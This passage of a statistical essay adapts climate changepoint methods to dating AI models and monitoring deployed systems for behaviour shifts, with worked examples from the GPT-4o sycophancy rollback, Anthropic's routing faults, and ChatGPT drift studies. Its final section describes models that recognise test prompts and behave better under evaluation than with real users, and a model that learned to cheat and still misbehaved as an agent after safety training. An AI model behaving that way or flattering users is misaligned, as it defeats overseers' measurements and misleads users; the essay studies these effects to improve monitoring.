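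Staffing may matter more than any of the waiting periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If its models' scores rise more slowly in 2027, the cause could be fewer researchers, later training, longer waits before release, or some mixture.

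The announcement gives analysts a date that they didn't find by searching, so the lower threshold for a known date could apply. But a model that starts pretraining in January will come out an unknown number of months later, so the pretraining delay doesn't predict a break at 30 November itself. An analyst who wants to use the lower threshold should write down the expected date and direction of the change before the next scores appear.

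### Other ways to date and choose models

The simplest fix is to date each model by the end of its training. This removes the effect of changes in the delay between training and release, whether a company, a government or a commercial deadline caused them. It doesn't correct for developers choosing which models to disclose, because a model the developer never mentioned has no date of any kind. Release dates are still the right choice for questions such as how AI affects jobs or crime, because when people could use a model matters much more there than when its training finished.

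The end of training is an imprecise date because developers continue with reinforcement learning and other adjustments after pretraining, and they can make several models from one base. In METR's chart of Anthropic's scores, two unreleased models share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Three weeks hardly affects a slope measured over a year, but it would matter for a line through two models released 61 days apart.

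METR addresses a different part of the problem by including unreleased models that a company held back because they were too dangerous, too expensive or not good enough to sell. But outside analysts have no list of Anthropic's internal models, so they can't check whether others would have lowered the slope.

Adding unreleased models can also introduce a bias if they appear only in the recent part of the record, because the older models' dates would include a release delay and the newest models' dates would not. If the old delay was two months, 14 months of progress would appear to take 12, and a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.6. This could affect METR's result, because the internal models that raised the estimate to 1.9 were recent. The two that share dates with their public versions should add little bias, because their dates include the same delay. For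 the others, the size of the effect depends on which event supplied the date. To be consistent, an analyst would date every model in the series by the same event.

Testing models on a fixed schedule would produce data most like regular thermometer readings. A developer would save its best internal model on a set date, such as the first day of every quarter, and run it through the same tests whether or not it planned to release anything. The dates would no longer depend on the scores, and equal gaps would make autocorrelation easier to model. METR did something related for safety when it reviewed the risk from Anthropic's "July 15th models", which were labeled by date.

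A fixed schedule wouldn't add much statistical power. Quarterly checkpoints over four years would give 17 data points, about as many as the release series have now, and successive checkpoints of one training run would share many of their errors. The schedule would instead remove the bias introduced when developers choose the release date. Developers could still influence the results by deciding which internal model counts as the best, tuning it to the tests, or timing a training run to finish just before or after a scheduled date.

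Outside evaluators working inside the companies could limit this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of AI legislation, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Such a law would create a dated record of both events for every company, including for models that were never released, but the public would benefit only if somebody published the dates.

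Without inside information, analysts can still compare results across different ways of choosing models, as Epoch AI did with its four versions of the data. The version limited to main numbered releases is useful because it includes models that set no record but leaves out minor variants. Epoch's analysts also scored some forecasts day by day, so that months with many releases wouldn't count for more than quiet ones. The acceleration still appeared in these checks, so the choice of models or a burst of releases probably doesn't explain it. But all four versions use release dates, so they would all have shown the same false acceleration if every developer had shortened its delay before release in 2024.

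Developers could settle the question about delays by publishing the dates on which they finished training their released models. Those dates would let anyone calculate how much of a slope ratio came from a change in the delay. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence hardly applies here, because the completion dates of models that are a year or two old would give rivals very little help.

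## Behaviour shifts in the logs of deployed systems

The operator of a deployed AI system can fix the measurement times before seeing any results, so a monitoring log avoids the problem of developers choosing when a model appears. The log can also be long enough for the climate methods to work as intended. An operator might record a chatbot's hourly refusal rate, the share of its code that fails to run, or the number of actions that a safety filter flags.

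### Cycles, growth and changed instruments

Most features of a temperature record have a counterpart in such a log.

| Temperature record | Monitoring log | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | Daily and weekly cycles in use | Subtract the usual value for that hour |
| Long-term warming | Growth in users, with a changing mix of requests | Use rates instead of counts, and allow for a trend |
| Runs of warm or cold days | Long conversations and bursts of similar requests | Estimate φ and prewhiten |
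| Moved station or new gauge | New grader, prompt or test setup | Record the date and measure the offset |

Different people use a chatbot at noon on Tuesday and at midnight on Saturday, so the refusal rate varies with the hour and the day. The amount of noise also varies. Lund and colleagues mention places where January temperatures vary about five times as much as July ones, and in a log the measured rate is noisier in quiet hours. If the true refusal rate is 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for an hour with 100 requests and 0.22 for an hour with 10,000. The analyst should therefore subtract the usual average for that hour of the week from each reading, then divide by the usual standard deviation for that hour. But a week has 168 hours, and a month of data has only four or five readings for each. Using one daily pattern for weekdays and another for weekends reduces the number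 of averages to 48.

As a system gains users, the number of flagged actions rises even if nothing else changes. Dividing by the number of requests corrects for this, but not for a change in who the users are. Suppose a system refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 8% of medical ones. If medical requests grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8%, even though the system treats every request as before. Correcting for that requires keeping separate logs for different kinds of request, or reweighting them to a fixed mix.

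Requests are also clustered into conversations. If an average conversation contains ten requests, and outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the hourly rate is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if requests were independent. Ten thousand requests then estimate the rate about as precisely as 2,700 independent ones would. A conversation that runs past the hour contributes correlated outcomes to consecutive hourly rates, which is one source of autocorrelation.

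Rare events need separate treatment because their counts don't follow a normal curve. If a system averages two flagged actions a day, it will have five or more by chance on about 5% of days, twice as often as expected for a threshold based on the normal curve. Weekly totals follow the normal curve more closely.

Changing the grader is the closest equivalent to moving a thermometer. Many operators use a second AI model to grade the first model's answers, and a new version of that grader may be stricter. Operators can measure the size of the artificial shift directly by scoring a few hundred saved responses with both versions.

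A model's settings are also part of the measuring instrument. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and is not the Anthropic scientist mentioned earlier, deliberately trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it looked no different from a model trained on correct advice even when 75% of its training advice was harmful, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns down reasoning to save money can therefore produce a sharp break in the log without changing the model's weights. The break is real for users if they get the new setting too, but it is an artefact if only the test setup changed.

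### Subtracting a reference series

Meteorologists distinguish a moved thermometer from a change in the weather by comparing a weather station's record with a neighbouring station's. They subtract the neighbour's record (the reference series) from the station's own (the target series) to remove the weather the two stations share, then search the difference for changepoints.

An analyst can run the same prompts every day on the deployed AI system and on an unchanged model, such as an open-weight model whose files the analyst has saved. The analyst then scores both sets of answers with the same grader and subtracts one score from the other. If the grader becomes stricter, both scores should fall and the difference should stay roughly the same.

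Subtraction has a price, because the reference has noise of its own. Write T for the target and R for the reference, suppose that both have variance γ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

Var(T − R) = γ + γ − 2ργ = 2γ(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than γ only if 2(1 − ρ) < 1, which means ρ > 1/2. If ρ is below 1/2, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. Lund and colleagues state this rule for neighbouring weather stations, and remark that nobody would subtract an uncorrelated station's series.

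To apply the rule, suppose both daily scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the analyst compares the 30 days before a known update with the 30 days after it. The last column gives the size of shift that this comparison would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level if the days are independent.

| Series | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
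| Difference, ρ = 0.2 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Difference, ρ = 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Difference, ρ = 0.8 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Difference, ρ = 0.95 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

Neighbouring weather stations easily pass the test because the same cold front crosses both, but two AI models may not. If the prompts are the same every day, their difficulty doesn't vary, so the daily noise comes mostly from the randomness in each model's answers, which is independent between models. Kaplan found that the model contributed more of the noise than the AI judge did. Suppose 80% of the variance in each score comes from the model and 20% from daily variation in the grading, which both series share. The correlation is then 0.2, and subtracting one series from the other raises the variance by 60%.

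One way around this is to run the reference ten times as often and average the results, which cuts the variance of its private noise to a tenth. The difference then has a variance of 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88 times the target's, so subtracting the reference reduces the variance slightly instead of increasing it a lot. Another way is to draw fresh prompts each day and give the same ones to both models, so that a hard batch lowers both scores together. If privacy rules allow it, replaying a sample of real requests on the frozen model would also remove much of the effect of a changing mix of users.

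One can also subtract only part of the reference. The fraction that minimizes the variance is ρ times the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the reference's. It leaves a variance of γ(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than γ. At ρ = 0.4, plain subtraction increases the variance by 20%, while partial subtraction reduces it by 16%. But partial subtraction removes only part of a shared shift, so it protects less against a changed grader. For fixed prompts, I think that protection is a stronger reason to use a reference than the reduction in variance.

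When Lund and colleagues subtracted one North Dakota station's record from that of another nearby, the seasonal cycle largely disappeared, but significant autocorrelation remained. Any break in the reference also appears in the difference. A hosted model with a fixed name is therefore a risky reference, because its provider may change the software or hardware underneath it. Climatologists reduce this risk by using many references, sometimes as many as 40. A shift that appears in the difference between the target and every reference almost certainly belongs to the target.

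If the reference runs on the same servers as the deployed system, a server fault may lower both scores and not show up in the difference between them. An analyst who wants to catch such faults needs a reference on separate machines. A change that affects both models can also create a false shift in the difference. For example, a new grader that penalises long answers will lower the score of a model that writes long answers more than the score of one that writes short answers.

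### Deciding as the data arrive

An operator who wants to catch faults quickly needs a sequential, or online, detection method. This updates a statistic with every new reading and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Fan and colleagues published such a method for autocorrelated data in July 2026.

It builds on a recursion by E. S. Page. Suppose the readings have a normal level of 0 and independent noise with variance 1, and the operator wants to detect a rise to a level μ. After each reading x, the score becomes

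new score = max(0, old score) + μ(2x − μ)

A reading adds to the score if it is closer to μ than to 0, and subtracts from it otherwise. With μ = 1, the readings 0.3, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 give scores of −0.4, −2.0, 1.4, 2.2 and 4.0. The score is negative after the second reading, so it restarts from zero at the third. If it crosses the threshold before going negative again, the third reading is the estimated start of the shift.

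In practice, nobody knows μ in advance. An earlier algorithm called FOCuS solves the recursion for all values of μ at once and discards past dates that can no longer become the best estimate of when the shift happened. After 10,000 readings, it has only about ten candidate dates to check.

Fan and colleagues extended this to autocorrelated noise. They first prewhiten the readings. When the level shifts by Δ, the first prediction error moves by the full Δ, because the prediction is based on a reading from before the shift. Later errors move by only (1 − φ)Δ. Evidence grows with the square of the shift, so at φ = 0.8 the first reading after a change carries as much information as 25 later ones. A standard test on prewhitened data assumes a constant shift and loses most of the information in that first reading. The new method instead tests for a full shift in the first error and smaller shifts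 in the later ones.

The analyst sets the threshold by simulation. They estimate φ from an initial stretch with no change, called the probation period, and generate many artificial streams with that φ and no change. In each stream, they estimate φ again from a new probation period, run the detector, and record the highest score. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of streams, say 5%, exceed it. The threshold therefore allows for both repeated checking and errors in estimating φ.

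Fan and colleagues tried three detectors on three sets of about 800,000 performance readings from telecommunications equipment. They set each detector to a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million readings. The table shows average delays, measured in readings, for changes that both the independent-noise and the autoregressive detectors found.

| Dataset | Found, independent noise | Found, prewhitened | Found, autoregressive | Delay, independent noise | Delay, autoregressive |
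|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

Ignoring autocorrelation usually produces false alarms, but here it produced missed changes, because the independent-noise detector's threshold had already been raised in simulations to prevent them. Nobody knows how many changes the equipment had, so the larger counts don't prove that the new method is more accurate. The first dataset has a detection about every 200 readings, while the method assumes a probation period of 1,000 readings with no change. Either the changes bunch together, or some of them fell in the probation period and distorted the estimate of φ. The shorter delays are more convincing, because they were measured on changes that two detectors both found.

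The probation period is the main obstacle to using the method on AI systems. In simulations with a short probation period and strong autocorrelation, the new method did worse than the one that ignored autocorrelation. A thousand hourly readings take six weeks, and a provider may change a busy product several times in those weeks. Readings taken every five minutes would add up to a thousand in three and a half days, but that is too short to cover a weekly cycle. The method also has no seasonal component, so the operator has to remove cycles from the data first.

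Assuming autocorrelation that isn't there slows detection. After a shift, the first prediction error moves by the full amount, but later ones move by only 1 − φ times the shift, so evidence builds up at (1 − φ)² times the rate it would if φ were correctly set to zero. With a wrongly assumed φ of 0.5, a small shift takes roughly four times as long to detect, and with 0.9 roughly a hundred times as long. A large shift can set off the alarm with the first error alone. This helps explain why the wrong assumption ruined detection of small shifts in the simulations described earlier but did little harm with large ones.

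### Updates with a known date

When a provider announces an update, the analyst needs only a before-and-after comparison. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early example, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. According to Kaplan's survey, the researchers also asked the same version twice and found that its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the version or model. That kind of noise is far too small to explain a 33-point fall.

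Critics disputed what had changed, objecting that the study confused format with ability. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more formatting mistakes in code in June than in March, and a correct program with stray marks around it fails an automatic test. The prime-number result is open to a similar doubt, because a model that had switched to giving the same answer every time would score 50% if half the numbers were prime. The study names a reduced ability to follow instructions as a common factor behind many of the changes. The shift in the scores was real, but it was not good evidence that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

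On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI knew exactly when the shift happened but still nearly missed it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

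OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, giving the new version to a small share of users while the rest kept the old one. The users who kept the old version provide a nearly ideal reference series for a monitoring log, because daily cycles, growth and news events affect both groups alike. The test failed because it measured approval rather than sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version, and part of the update's training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, so a changepoint test on approval ratings might well have detected an improvement. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy among its release checks and launched on the basis of the quantitative results.

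In a later case, a simple word count was the right measure. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI counted some of its verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The launch date was known, so the search was over words rather than dates. If an analyst tests 10,000 words at the 5% level, chance alone will make about 500 seem to have changed. But a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses had asked for those two words before the count, so they hardly needed a correction for multiple testing.

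Most of the goblin mentions came from a small part of the traffic. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces them to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Logging each personality separately would have made the source obvious.

### Changes that nobody announced

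Outsiders often don't know when a deployed model was updated, so they have no specific date to test. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated fixed tests on ChatGPT through 2023 and inferred from jumps in the scores that OpenAI might have updated the model without saying so. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On recognising emotions, it rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell back to 25.10% by September. If each monthly test had 500 questions marked right or wrong, the fall on the Wikipedia questions would be about three standard errors, and the rise on emotions only about one and a half. A change of one and a half standard errors is not unusual when there are several tasks and months to choose from, so only the fall on the Wikipedia questions is fair evidence of an update.

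Jerry Kaplan describes a more recent comparison in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API. They found a worrying reversal in the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations. Two measurements can show that behaviour changed, but not when it changed or whether the change was sudden or gradual. Interpreting them also requires comparing the unchanged model with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test, to show how much two samples differ by chance.

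Faults in the equipment that runs a model are even harder to find than updates, because they may affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025. The first, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The other two began on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

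Suppose 10% of requests normally fail, and sending a request to the wrong server raises its chance of failure by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises by 0.16 points. To detect that rise 80% of the time, an analyst would need about 550,000 independent graded requests before the change and as many after it. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the rise is 3.2 points, and about 1,500 requests on each side are enough. So it isn't surprising that the fault went unnoticed for weeks, though an hourly check of real traffic should have caught it at its peak.

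The requests were also not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while many others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints were contradictory. User reports led Anthropic to investigate. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

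A reference series was available in this case because Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If the same prompts had been sent to Anthropic's own service and to Google's, the gap between the results would have widened from 29 August, and the comparison would have cancelled out the effect of the model itself.

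Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another decline in Claude Code's quality, in 2026, to three separate changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April made the system repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages short, then removed it on 20 April after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

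The set of active changes therefore shifted six times in 47 days. Users experienced this as one vague decline, and a search for a single changepoint would probably also have failed to separate the shifts. The API was unaffected, so testing the models directly through it would have shown no decline. A decline in Claude Code but not in the API points to a cause in the product built around the model.

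An outside tracker would have had little chance of catching the last change. Suppose it ran 50 programming tasks a day with a success rate of 55%. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 2,150 tasks, or 43 days, even if the earlier success rate were known exactly, and the instruction lasted four days. (Repeating the same tasks every day reduces the noise somewhat, but not by enough.)

Some hidden changes are deliberate. A Russian-language news report, *Anthropic ввела в Claude тихий саботаж разработки моделей машинного обучения* (2026), quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in which Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the models' usefulness for developing rival frontier models. Users would see no notice and no switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even if every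 affected request failed, detecting the change in the overall failure rate would take more than 15 million graded requests from each side of the change. An affected organisation could see the change within days in its own log, if it had kept one.

Whether a change is silent depends on the observer. Anthropic knew when it had altered its load balancing, but outsiders did not. But when a company makes many changes, knowing their dates may not make a shift easier to detect. For a single logged change, the usual threshold of 1.96 applies. For 40 in a month, correcting for multiple tests raises the threshold to about 3.2, slightly above the 3.1 for a search over every date. The log still helps identify the cause once the analyst has found a shift. A gradual rollout has no single date, so a before-and-after test should leave out the days of the rollout.

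### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise fixed test prompts as a test and behave better on them than it does with real users. If a new version recognises tests more often, its scores improve even if its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, a its rate of bad behaviour on those, and b its rate on everything else. The measured rate is

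ra + (1 − r)b

If a = 2%, b = 10%, and an update raises r from 20% to 70%, the measured rate falls from 8.4% to 4.4%. Users whose conversations never resemble a test still meet bad behaviour 10% of the time. A changepoint test would correctly report a large shift, which an operator would mistake for the model becoming safer.

This is a change in the measurement, like moving a weather station, but subtracting a reference series can't remove it. The frozen model still recognises the prompts at the same rate, so the whole false improvement remains in the difference between the two series. Regrading old answers doesn't help either, because the grader scored them correctly the first time.

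How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Jerry Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, results on the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than results on the others, though he does not rule out an effect. He also cites contrary evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a model that had learned to cheat in training. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. The model need not have recognised a test for this to happen, but a log built only from chat prompts would still fail to show the misbehaviour.

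The best check is to grade a sample of real conversations for the same behaviour and plot the gap between the rates in real and test conversations. In the example above, the gap would jump from 1.6 to 5.6 points at the update, while the rate in real conversations would stay flat. If the behaviour had actually improved, both rates would have fallen.
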